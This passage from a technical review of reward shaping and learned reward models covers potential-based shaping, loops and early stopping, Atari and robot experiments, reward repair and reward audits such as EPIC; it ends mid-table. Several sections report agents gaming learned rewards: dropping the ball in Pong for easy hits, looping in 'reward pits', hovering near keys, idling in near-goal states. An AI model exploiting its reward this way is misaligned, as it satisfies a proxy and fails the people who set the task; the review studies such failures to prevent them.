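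It is unclear how far this applies to text. People who rate language models usually compare whole responses to a single prompt, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that treating each response as one decision largely removes the differences between the models of how people choose. They expect those differences to matter more when people judge longer sequences of decisions. Raters of text may still be trying to teach, though. The same paper cites studies in which annotators who believed their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil the norms they wanted it to follow.

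## Simulations in small worlds: exploration, loops and early stopping

Researchers can study how accidental shaping affects an agent by simulating a grid of a few dozen cells. They can write the true reward, use it to generate the raters' choices, and calculate the best policy. They can then compare agents that learn from different versions of the reward.

During training, an agent acts on rough estimates of what each action is worth, and shaping changes those estimates from the first step. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore lead agents to explore different places, and after a fixed amount of training one agent may have found the goal while the other hasn't.

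### Shaping as a starting guess

Q-learning, a standard method in these simulations, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it corrects the entry by a fraction α of the error:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions available in the new state. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same corrections as one without shaping whose estimates start Φ(s) higher.

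Two learners are compared in the three-state example, with Φ(M) = 0.6, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. One receives the true reward plus the shaping reward and starts with every estimate at 0. The other receives only the true reward but starts with an estimate of 0.6 for both moves out of M. Each goes from S to M and back to S.

| | Shaping, estimates start at 0 | No shaping, estimates start at Φ |
|---|---|---|
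| Error for S to M | 0.54 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.54 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0 = 0.54 |
| New estimate for S to M | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Error for M to S | −0.6 + 0.9 × 0.27 − 0 ≈ −0.36 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.27 − 0.6 ≈ −0.36 |
| New estimate for M to S | −0.18 | 0.42 |
| Estimate for M to G, still untried | 0 | 0.6 |

The errors match because starting with higher estimates adds γΦ(s′) through the maximum and subtracts Φ(s) through the last term, which together make up the shaping reward. At M, the two learners' estimates always differ by 0.6 for both actions, so the learners rank the actions the same way and will both try G next.

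This holds for any rule that chooses actions using only the differences between their estimated values in a given state, which Wiewiora calls an advantage-based policy. Most common rules qualify, including ε-greedy, which acts at random a small fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The proof covers Q-learning with a table, and Wiewiora extends it to related methods. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the result holds for neural networks. The result also requires a fixed potential.

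Potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the agent's initial value estimates, so the effect of a bad potential fades as experience corrects those estimates. With a bonus for every visit, the agent keeps receiving the extra reward however much it learns.

### How the guess steers exploration

If the guess is good, the agent heads for useful states before it has received any reward. A bad guess can slow the agent more if it is too low than if it is too high. Wiewiora notes that in deterministic environments, a learner whose estimates start too high finds the goal in a time that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, while the time can grow exponentially if the estimates start too low.

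An agent whose estimates start too high moves on from each action it tries, because the result is worse than expected. If the estimates start too low, the first action it tries may look better than the rest, and only random moves will take it elsewhere. With ε = 0.05 and four possible moves, the chance of making one particular unattractive move is 0.0125, and the chance of making three in a row is about two in a million.

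High initial estimates in the wrong place can also waste a lot of time. Suppose a storeroom has ten cells, each with potential v, and contains no reward. A first move from one of its cells to another has an error of γv − v, so it lowers the estimate by α(1 − γ)v. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is a thousandth of v. The agent must make the same move about 700 times to halve its estimate, and with four moves in each of ten cells, it could spend roughly 28,000 steps in the room before all the estimates there halve.

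Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, 2026) calculated the best policy in another three-state world under four potentials, one of them misleading and 10 to 20 times as large as the true reward. The best policy was the same under all four. They warn that a bad potential can still slow learning without limit, but they couldn't measure this in their training runs because they had switched the shaping off to save computing time.

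The starting guess also helps explain why shaping by straight-line distance increased deaths in lava in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiment. Halfway to the goal, a safe cell has a potential of about −0.5, but lava ends the run, so its potential must be 0. The agent in effect starts with a higher estimate for lava than for the ground around it. Stepping into the lava earns about 0.5 in shaping, while the best step toward the goal earns about 0.12. The shaping adds the same total over a whole run either way, but early in training the agent mostly sees the immediate reward.

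Even a perfect potential can fail to speed up learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the exact optimal values as the potential on a grid of 625 cells. Q-learning converged quickly when its estimates started at 0, but didn't converge within 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

The first correction raises an estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀, where Q₀ is the starting estimate. With this potential, the right moves earn exactly 0. If Q₀ is 1, even the right moves lower their estimates, so the agent has to try every move, perhaps several times. If Q₀ is −1, some wrong moves also raise their estimates, and the agent may settle on whichever it tried first.

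One remedy is to add a constant to the potential everywhere except where a run ends, so that the usual reward per step matches (1 − γ)Q₀. On a grid where only the goal gave a reward, the agent reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched. When every step cost 1, even the matching constant failed in some runs. Reaching the time limit counted as an ending with a potential of 0, which produced a large shaping reward, so the agent kept returning to places where time had run out before.

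A designer can adjust this constant, but in accidental shaping it comes from fitting the reward model. Whether good guidance speeds up learning therefore depends partly on luck.

### When shaping saves experience

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) works out how much less experience a learner needs when it has a rough guess of each state's optimal value. The learner knows the true reward, and its guess Ṽ(s) may be too low by at most a factor of β. Like many exploration methods, it adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, but it makes the bonus smaller where Ṽ is low. It also caps its estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s).

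Suppose the best route from the start is worth 0.8, and a door leads to a corridor whose value is guessed to be 0.4. If β is 1.5, the corridor can be worth at most 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which is less than 0.8. The learner can therefore give up on it after a few visits, along with every state it could reach only through that door. If β is 2.5, the limit is 1 and the learner has to search the corridor. Gupta and colleagues proved that when the learner uses the guess this way, the reward it loses during learning depends mainly on the number of states that can't be ruled out from the guess, rather than the total number.

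In maze experiments, the guessed value of each cell was its true optimal value with a random error. The guesses reduced exploration most when the agent started between two corridors and only one led to the goal. They helped much less in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Errors of up to a factor of 1.5 made little difference, but very large errors slowed learning, especially when the agent had to pass through the badly valued cells to reach the goal.

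An agent that trains on accidental shaping never sees the guess separately, so it can't use it merely as an upper limit.

A second kind of guidance rewards the agent for learning about its environment. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, distinguish the value of opportunity, the return the agent could expect from its present position given only what it knew at the start, from the value of information, the extra return it can expect because of what it has since learned. They compared the two in Mountain Car, where a car at the bottom of a valley must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach a flag. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until the car reaches the flag.

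| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the lowest point | The car climbed further early on, then learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus |
| Potential equal to the current distance | No reward hacking, but no help with learning |
| Potential based on the greatest distance so far in training | The car learned to reach the flag sooner, without reward hacking |

A rater who likes the car to be far up the slope would give something like the first reward, and one who likes it to be climbing would give something closer to the second. The second probably fails because the car has to roll back down to gain speed and loses reward when it does. The third avoids this because a record never falls. But it depends on the history of training, so a reward model that scores each clip on its own couldn't learn it.

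Lidayan and colleagues also proved that if a potential is bounded and never decreases during training, its effect on the best policy eventually becomes negligible. They illustrated this with an agent choosing among 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the potential was the number of levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers than it did without shaping and still settled on the right one. When the agent instead received a bonus for varying its recent pulls, it kept switching between the right lever and the others.

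Potential-based shaping can work worse than no shaping. In a grid-world experiment in *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, automatically generated potentials made learning slightly unstable and led to a suboptimal policy. With another learning algorithm, the agent ended up behaving as safely as possible but earning no reward.

### Learning from an approximate advantage

Knox and colleagues tested accidental shaping directly. They simulated raters who choose by regret, then fitted a reward as if the raters had chosen by partial return, so the fitted reward approximates optimal advantage. They used 100 random grids, each 5 to 10 cells high and 3 to 15 wide, with 100,000 error-free choices per grid. Each grid had one cell that ended the run successfully, and some also had cells that ended it badly. Every step carried a penalty of 1.

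Q-learning then trained for 1,600 episodes on each of three rewards. It learned fastest from the exact advantage, next fastest from the learned advantage and slowest from the true reward, and both differences were clear (p < 0.00003). Wiewiora's result would predict this order, because training on the exact advantage with estimates that start at 0 is equivalent to training on the true reward with estimates that start at each state's optimal value. Training on a learned advantage gives the agent an approximate version of those starting estimates.

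The comparison somewhat favours the learned advantage, because Knox and colleagues tuned Q-learning on ten learned advantage functions they already knew could lead to optimal behaviour. A person would also need 83 to 139 hours, at three to five seconds per answer, to supply 100,000 choices for one small grid.

Training on these rewards is also unnecessary if the raters choose by regret, because the agent can take the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. Knox and colleagues call this the greedy approach and used it to measure the harm done by treating the advantage as a reward.

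### Why a constant decides when the agent stops

Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine whether the learned reward includes a constant added at every step. Such a constant can affect an agent that adds up rewards over time. It doesn't affect the greedy agent, because adding the same number to every action's reward doesn't change which action has the highest reward.

Suppose the robot is ten steps from its charger, each step has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. A step toward the charger has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, since the robot uses one step to move away and another to return. A nearby exit ends the run in one step with a true reward of −15. Docking would have given a total reward of −10, so the advantage of leaving is −5. The table shows what happens when the fitted function equals the advantage plus a constant.

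| Constant per step | Docking | Taking the exit | Each lap of pacing forward and back | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −2 | Dock |
| 1.1 | 11 | −3.9 | 0.2 | Never stop |
| −0.6 | −6 | −5.6 | −3.2 | Take the exit |

With the constant at 1.1, the robot earns only 0.2 per lap, but it can repeat the lap forever. With the constant at −0.6, the ten steps to the charger reduce its total reward by more than the penalty for leaving early does.

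Knox and colleagues used this reasoning to predict how loops, which they define as stretches of behaviour that start and end in the same state, affect whether an agent stops. If any loop has a positive total under the learned reward, an agent that doesn't discount can collect unlimited reward by repeating it, so it never stops. If every loop has a negative total, continuing forever accumulates an unlimited penalty, so the agent has to end the run somewhere. Discounting weakens both effects.

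The simulations tested the prediction in 90 very small grids of 3 to 10 cells. The best policy ended the episode in 60 of them and carried on forever in the other 30. For each grid, the simulations varied the number of choices (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the clips (one or two steps) and whether the choices contained random errors. Each of the resulting 1,080 runs compared the greedy agent with one that treated the learned function as a reward.

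The two agents performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which agent did better. A positive loop hurt the reward-maximizing agent when it should have stopped and helped it when it should have carried on. Negative loops had the opposite effects. In the remaining two runs, both agents were near-optimal, with scores less than 0.1 apart on a scale where 1 is optimal.

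Knox and colleagues developed the hypothesis while studying 90 small grids and seem to have tested it on the same ones, so the result of 73 out of 75 isn't independent confirmation. The argument about loops is strong enough without that result, at least for deterministic tasks with little discounting. Knox and colleagues can't yet explain why the best loop turns out positive in one run and negative in another. A larger world contains more loops, and a single loop with rewards that are slightly too high could trap an agent.

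Knox and colleagues also tested their remedy of including steps after a run has ended in the training data. In 30 of the larger grids, including these steps moved the learned value of the best action in each state closer to 0 at every training set size (p < 10⁻⁷). Agents that treated the learned function as a reward also performed better, except with the smallest training set of 300 choices. But the values didn't reach exactly 0, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias toward or against stopping often remains.

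Researchers had already encountered this bias in imitation learning. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, uses a discriminator like the one in Fu and colleagues' method, and the agent's reward is a function of the discriminator's estimate D. A run earns nothing more once it ends, so when the reward is log D, which is never positive, the agent has a reason to stop early. Other versions use rewards that are never negative, which give the agent a reason to keep going. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects termination bias and survival bias.

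In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two three-state worlds to expose such biases. In both, the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or end the run early. Every step earns 1 in one world and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first world and did worse than random behaviour in the second. A third succeeded in the second world and failed in the first. A researcher who tested in only one of these worlds could easily have mistaken a biased implementation for a good one.

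*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposed learning a reward for the state after a run ends instead of assuming it is 0. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* argues that this doesn't work when a run can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. This objection applies to the robot with a charger and a bad exit.

### Exploring while the reward is still changing

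In most of these experiments, the reward is fixed before the agent starts training. When people instead compare clips of the agent's behavior during training, the agent's exploration also determines what the reward model can learn.

Freire and colleagues tested the method of Christiano and colleagues on a path with ten junctions. Each junction has two choices, one of which leads to a dead end, and the only reward comes at the end of the path. An agent choosing at random gets there once in 1,024 attempts on average. The simulated raters compared clips by their true reward, so their comparisons provided no useful information until the agent had succeeded at least once. The method did worse on this task than methods that learn from demonstrations.

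The researchers suspect that the agent can also fail to return to good states it has already found. When the agent first reaches a good state, the reward model has never seen that state and gives it an essentially random score. If the score is low, the agent learns to stay away, and raters may never see enough clips of the state to correct the score. Acting at random 10% of the time while collecting clips improved performance on this path and made results more stable across the other tasks. A bonus for unfamiliar behaviour also helped on the path, but performed poorly on two tasks with many more states, perhaps because the agent explored too much.

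Accidental shaping could help here. Raters who judge by progress would prefer a clip that passes four junctions to one that passes two, even though neither contains any reward. The agent could then learn the path one junction at a time. But if the raters were wrong about the path, the agent would avoid the places where new clips could correct them. Freire and colleagues didn't simulate raters who judge by progress.

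### From tables to networks

A table stores a separate estimate for each action in each state, but correcting one estimate in a neural network also changes others, including those for states the agent has never visited. Müller and Kudenko therefore tried to match the potential only to the usual reward per step when using a network, not to the network's starting estimates.

They tested this in two tasks with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Cart Pole, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, learning was faster with shifts that lowered the shaping reward or left it unchanged, while shifts that raised it kept performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, where the agent gets a reward of −1 for every step, it solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and a shift of 1 worked best. The effect therefore had the same direction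 with small networks as in the grids, although exact matching mattered less in Cart Pole.

Other failures in small networks don't have a simple explanation. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents could see only a five-by-five square of the grid around them, some that were trained with the usually helpful shortest-path bonus got stuck in loops and never learned the task. The bonus slightly rewarded standing still, which seemed a likely cause, but shifting the potential to penalize standing still didn't fix the problem.

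The small grids may exaggerate the danger of loops, because Knox and colleagues calculated the best policy for each learned reward and so found any loop that increased the total reward, whereas a network trained by trial and error might never discover it. The grids may also understate the danger, because a large reward model has to score many situations that no rater has seen, and its errors there need not resemble a constant added to every step. Learned rewards have trapped agents playing Atari games, so trained networks can find at least some of these loops.

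## Experiments with game-playing and robot agents

Agents that use deep networks find the loops and resting places that accidental shaping creates. Human expectations are only one source of that shaping, and probably weren't the source in the best-known cases. The classic experiments date from 2017 and 2018, when researchers first trained deep networks on rewards learned from comparisons of clips. Since 2025, researchers have mostly tried to repair flawed rewards or to use learned rewards only as potentials.

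### When comparisons beat the true reward

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. People supplied 700 comparisons per robot task and 5,500 per game. In separate runs, simulated raters always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 human labels, the robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. In three cases, agents trained on comparisons did surprisingly well, and the researchers attributed each result to reward shaping.

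Robots trained on a reward fitted to 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. The suggested reason is that the fitted reward is positive for any behaviour usually followed by high reward. Human expectations can't have shaped this reward, because the simulated raters counted only the reward inside the clip. If it was better shaped, the shaping came from the network giving similar rewards to similar-looking states and neighbouring moments.

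In a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, training on human labels clearly worked better than training on simulated ones. But the researchers had told the raters to judge first by whether the robot was standing upright and to use speed only as a tie-breaker, so the shaping was designed into the instructions rather than the code.

The driving game Enduro is the best example of helpful accidental shaping. The player has to pass other cars, which an agent steering at random rarely manages. The instructions told raters to favour passing cars and to judge only what they saw in the clip, but raters tended to reward any progress toward passing a car. The agent did better than one trained on the game's real score with the same algorithm, A3C.

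In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents with DQN instead of A3C. With 6,800 simulated labels and no human shaping, DQN scored about 1,600 on Enduro, where A3C had scored 0 with 5,500 simulated labels. The raters' shaping therefore seems to have made up for A3C's poor exploration, and DQN didn't need it. The result with human raters also came from a single run.

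### When human labels did worse

The 2018 team trained agents on nine Atari games, six of them from the earlier study. In the main setup, the agent began by imitating a few games recorded by an expert player, then trained for 50 million steps on a learned reward. Raters compared clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, and supplied up to 6,800 labels per run. The reward network saw the last four frames of the game but not the agent's action. The researchers hid the ends of lives and games from the agent, so its experience was effectively continuous.

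That makes the undetermined constant in the learned reward harmless, but a reward that depends only on what is on the screen can't fully subtract the value of the state the agent has just left. Four frames show some movement, so the network could learn to reward climbing a ladder more than standing on it, though the method doesn't require it to.

Most runs used simulated raters. When human contractors supplied the labels instead, the agent did better in Beamrider, about as well in most other games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues think shaping probably explains the gain in Beamrider, and they also attribute much of the drop in performance to it.

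In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learned reward model therefore rewarded every hit, although hitting the ball is a means to scoring. As a result, the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Breakout, the raters' preference may have come partly from their instructions. The 2017 instructions for that game began with hitting the ball with the paddle, and the 2018 raters may have had the same ones. The 2017 instructions for Pong covered only getting the ball past the opponent and not letting it past one's own paddle, so Pong is clearer evidence of the raters' own preference.

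In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with very sparse rewards, raters marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't reduce the score, and the agent became passive. Ibarz and colleagues call the penalty an attempt at shaping. The raters' choices don't show why they penalized death. A death costs the player progress, so the penalty could reflect expectations about the rest of the game. The raters might also simply have thought that dying was bad, in which case the learned reward matched what they wanted and the game's score was the wrong standard for judging it.

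Ibarz and colleagues had hoped that people would help most in games like this one, by encouraging promising exploration. The labels show that raters did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. This resulted in what they call "reward pits", where the agent repeated some fruitless behaviour indefinitely. The theory predicts this when raters reward an agent for being somewhere promising. Ibarz and colleagues didn't count the pits or measure how much of the lost score they account for.

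Label noise is the most obvious alternative explanation to shaping. The contractors mislabeled between 5% and 10% of comparisons, and Ibarz and colleagues added errors to simulated labels to test the effect of such error rates. Performance hardly fell in most games, but it fell badly in Montezuma's Revenge. Noise therefore explains part of the failure in Montezuma's Revenge, but little of it in Pong or Breakout.

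Chance is harder to rule out, because each experiment with human feedback was run only once, compared with three times for each one with simulated feedback, and deep reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs. The researchers' direct comparison of learned reward with game score over thousands of steps is better evidence. It shows a poor match in the same three games, though it covers only one reward model per game. Shaping looks like the best explanation for Pong, a likely one for Breakout, and one of several for Montezuma's Revenge.

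### Frozen and continually updated reward models

Both teams also tested what happens when the labels stop. Christiano and colleagues trained some reward models only on comparisons from the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly.

Ibarz and colleagues took the finished reward model from their best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. If the model contained helpful shaping, the new agent should have learned faster than the original, which had started with a poor reward model. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward kept rising while the score collapsed.

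Marklund and colleagues later studied the videos of these agents and found behavior that fit their theory. One video shows the agent stuck on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge, mentioned earlier. The agent has to use the ladder to reach a key, and the predicted reward is high as it climbs. In Private Eye, the agent paces below a window where a suspect is hiding. Sometimes it jumps and misses, which suggests that the reward model also rewards almost catching the suspect. Marklund and colleagues treat this reward for near misses as a separate fault.

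The conflation in these videos probably didn't come from human raters. The frozen models came from the best of several runs, and only the experiments with simulated raters had several runs. Those raters judged clips only by the score within them. Ibarz and colleagues instead point to timing, explaining that the learned reward matched the score only coarsely over short intervals and that agents could exploit rewards that came slightly too early or too late.

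Suppose picking up a key is worth 1 point, but the reward model spreads that point evenly over the five steps that end with the pickup. A 25-step clip can overlap those five steps in 29 positions. In 21 of them, the clip contains all five steps, so the predicted total is correct. Only the other 8 positions could reveal the error, and in a game with sparse rewards, few clips come near a key. An agent that hovers just short of the key can then collect 0.2 points of predicted reward on every step.

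Credit misplaced by timing would look just like credit from a rater who anticipated the key. It may be possible to tell the two apart by how far the credit lies from a scoring event. Credit misplaced by timing should mostly lie within a clip's length of the event, about 1.7 seconds here, while credit from a rater's expectations could appear much earlier.

The 2018 paper offers continued labelling as a remedy for these problems. It reports persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. With continued labelling, the score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, but the drop was temporary because raters could mark down an exploit once it became common.

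This works for behaviour that raters recognize as bad, but not for behaviour they like. The contractors who favoured hitting the ball in Pong, for example, kept labelling throughout training. Under the paper's schedule, the labelling rate also fell to about one eleventh of its initial value by the end of training, so a late exploit would have drawn fewer corrective labels than an early one.

Collecting more comparisons may not supply the information that comparisons leave out. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent did not learn to surface for air in any of the setups. The comparisons didn't show how many more points the game gives for rescuing divers than for shooting enemies, and staying underwater gave the agent more time to shoot.

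### Repairing a flawed reward

Continued labelling can also start from an existing hand-written reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds a learned correction g(s, a, s′) to such a reward. In each round, the method trains an agent on the corrected reward, collects comparisons between the agent's episodes and those of a reference policy, and refits the correction. Raters therefore always see the behaviour that the latest reward encourages.

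A comparison shows which episode is better but not which steps made it better, so the standard fitting procedure can raise the reward of poor actions just because they occurred in the preferred episode. This happened in these experiments. The repair method adds two penalties to prevent it. The first pushes the correction toward zero when the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. The second applies when the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, and it favors lowering the reward of the worse episode while leaving the better one unchanged.

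The team tested this method on four tasks with known reward hacking: setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes in a small grid. Episodes lasted between 100 and 5,760 steps. On a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1, policies trained on the repaired rewards ended above 0 in every task. The method significantly beat every alternative in at least one round in three of the tasks, and matched the best alternative in traffic control. The team ran each method only three times.

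Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used whole episodes to avoid depending on how people judge fragments, and they simulated all the labels from the true reward. The results therefore don't show what would happen with raters who judge behavior by where it is heading. A person might also struggle to compare two insulin records of 5,760 steps each. The repair may not last once the labels stop. When the researchers trained agents on the final rewards for longer, performance held up in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

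*When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses training statistics in place of the raters. A language model writes the shaping code, a short training run tests it, and the model revises it up to three times based on the results. One early version gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time.

| Shaping | DoorKey-8×8, success | KeyCorridor, success |
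|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| First version written by the language model | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| After revisions with diagnoses | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| After revisions with general advice and raw statistics | 87.6% | 70.7% |

Both tasks are grid worlds in which the agent has to get past a door to reach its goal. The last row weakens the case for diagnosis, because a standing list of common mistakes brought most of the benefit, and the difference between the last two rows isn't statistically significant. When the researchers gave the first version equally detailed instructions and repeated the comparison with three language models, none of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

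The warning for reward hacking also misfired. It went off when the shaped reward was high and the success rate was low. Hacking produces that pattern, but so does good shaping while the agent is still making progress toward its first success. In a test on KeyCorridor with only three runs per condition, removing the warning raised success from 71% to 100%.

### Progress as a reward and as a potential

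Robotics researchers now often ask a vision-language model how close a robot is to finishing its task. The answer is an estimate of progress, and therefore a rough estimate of value. Using it directly as a reward conflates reward and value by design. If researchers instead use it as the potential in a shaping term and add that term to a correct reward for completion, the best policy should stay the same.

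In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) compared two ways of adding learned scores to the reward on seven simulated robot-arm tasks. A small vision-language model chose which of two still images was closer to the goal, and a network learned scores from many such choices. The researchers added these scores to the reward for completing the task, either directly or in the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the score for state s.

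The direct version did about as well as the potential version on two tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave. On three others (pressing a button, turning on a burner and switching on a light), it interfered with learning and could settle on worse policies. On the last two, opening a drawer and opening a door, the labels were no better than always choosing the same image. On these two tasks, the direct version did worse than the completion reward alone, and the potential version did slightly better. Label accuracy across the seven tasks ranged from 47.7% to 75.3%.

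In another test on the door task, the researchers simulated a rater who was always wrong. The resulting potential pushed the agent away from the goal. The agent tended to learn more slowly at first than one with no shaping, but it still learned to open the door. This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of conflation in deep networks, because the same kind of learned score causes problems when used as a reward but does little lasting harm when used as a potential.

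Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robo-Dopamine* why the discount factor γ matters even when the reward is for making progress rather than for being in a good state. If the reward on each step is the change in progress, a robot that discounts future rewards also gets the leftover bonus described earlier for staying in states with high progress.

Suppose a robot is holding a plug next to a socket, with progress at 0.9. One attempt in five succeeds. The others reduce progress to 0.3, and the robot needs 20 steps to recover. With γ = 0.99, a success adds 0.1 to the return, and a failure subtracts about 0.06 once the recovery is counted. An attempt therefore lowers the return by about 0.03 on average, so the robot gets a higher return by holding still.

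Tan and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour on real robots. Across three tasks, success fell from 85.0% to 41.3% without the potential form, because the robot reached "good-enough" states and stayed there. The discount may not explain the whole drop. The plain progress reward they analyse has no separate reward for finishing, and in the plug example a completion reward of 1 would make trying worthwhile even without the γ. If the tested version also lacked a completion reward, the drop reflects both changes.

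In the ten simulated tasks, the full method finished only slightly ahead of training on completion alone (81.0% against 79.9%), but it needed 395 practice episodes rather than 560 to reach most of that performance. This is roughly what one would expect from the invariance theorem.

The theorem takes the completion reward as given, but here that reward comes from the same progress model, which counts the task as finished when estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the model mistakes a nearly inserted plug for an inserted one, the potential form will preserve the wrong goal. On 180 recordings of successes, partial successes and failures, the model judged the outcome correctly 92.8% of the time. The theorem helps even less with a reward model learned only from comparisons, because there is no separate completion reward to add a potential to.

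Many progress models learn from successful demonstrations, with elapsed time as the measure of progress, so their training data contain no examples of progress falling. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, point out that such a model's progress estimate may keep rising after a robot has dropped the cup it was carrying. They used about 100,000 records of real robots, including failures, and marked where progress stalled, fell or recovered. The model only had to learn that progress is lower after the drop than before it, so nobody had to assign an exact value to a dropped cup.

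They then froze the model and used its output as the shaping potential, which they set to zero at the end of each run. Across 40 simulated tasks, the average success rate was 18.16 percentage points higher than with the completion reward alone. On real robots, they compared success rates after 30 minutes of training.

| Real-robot tasks | Completion reward only | Best earlier progress model | Model trained on stalls and setbacks |
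|---|---|---|---|
| Three precise insertion tasks | 23.3% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
| Three object-handling tasks | 66.7% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

Freezing is less dangerous here than in the Atari experiments, because the completion reward stays separate and the potential can't outweigh it in the long run. But 30 minutes of practice is too short for a robot to benefit from this, and a model that rewards dropping the cup can still prevent most of the learning the robot might have done in that time.

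## Audits of learned reward functions

If a robot learns its task, the learned reward was good enough for that robot in that setting. That reward may be the true one plus harmless shaping, or a flawed one that happened to work. An auditor who knows the true reward, as the maker of a benchmark does, can remove the shaping by calculation and then compare the two rewards. Without the true reward, an auditor can only simplify the learned one, test it on invented inputs and look for anything that shouldn't be there.

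### Why direct comparison fails

The simplest audit measures how far the learned rewards are from the true ones. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this distance can be misleadingly large or small. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 puts it far from the original but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If a reward function's values are all close to zero, it is close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in reverse order.

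Correlation corrects for differences in scale but not for shaping, so an auditor who relies on it can reject a harmless reward and accept a harmful one. In the three-state example, shaping the true reward with the optimal values is harmless, but the shaped reward has a correlation of only 0.50 with the true reward over the three possible moves. Adding a bonus of 0.6 for entering M makes the agent loop forever, yet the resulting reward has a correlation of 0.80 with the true reward.

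Another common audit is to train an agent on the learned reward and observe its behavior. This takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. A good result can also be luck. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who prefers A to B and B to C, and a model that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the person's least preferred option.

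Low error on held-out data doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will behave well either. Skalse and colleagues note that such a test covers only the situations in the data, and that an agent maximizing the reward moves away from them. Suppose the robot's reward model is exactly right except in a cupboard, where it gives 1 per step instead of 0. If the cupboard appears in one of 10,000 recorded steps, the mean squared error is 0.0001. But with γ = 0.9, sitting in the cupboard returns 10 and docking returns at most 1, so the trained agent never docks. Its regret, the true return it loses by following the wrong policy, is as large as possible.

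Shaping can further inflate a reward model's test score. Suppose raters' answers imply a reward of 0.25 for each step toward the charger, −0.25 for each step away and an extra 1 for docking, and the test data contain 10 dockings in 10,000 steps. A model that predicts the step rewards correctly but omits the docking reward still explains about 98% of the variation in the scores. Once the shaping is removed, the model explains none of the remaining variation, because all of it comes from the docking reward.

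### Removing the shaping first

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, to avoid this. It first converts each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states drawn independently, A is a random action, and E is the average over them. A potential at s lowers the reward for every move out of s by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels it. Adding γ times the average reward for leaving s′ cancels the potential at s′ in the same way. The remaining average removes the leftover constant.

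EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

The table applies this to the three-state example, with all states equally likely. The averages include moves the agent can't make, such as jumping from S to G, so those moves need rewards too. The true reward is 1 for any move into G from another state, and the bonus applies to any move into M.

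| | True reward | Shaped with optimal values | Bonus of 0.6 for entering M |
|---|---|---|---|
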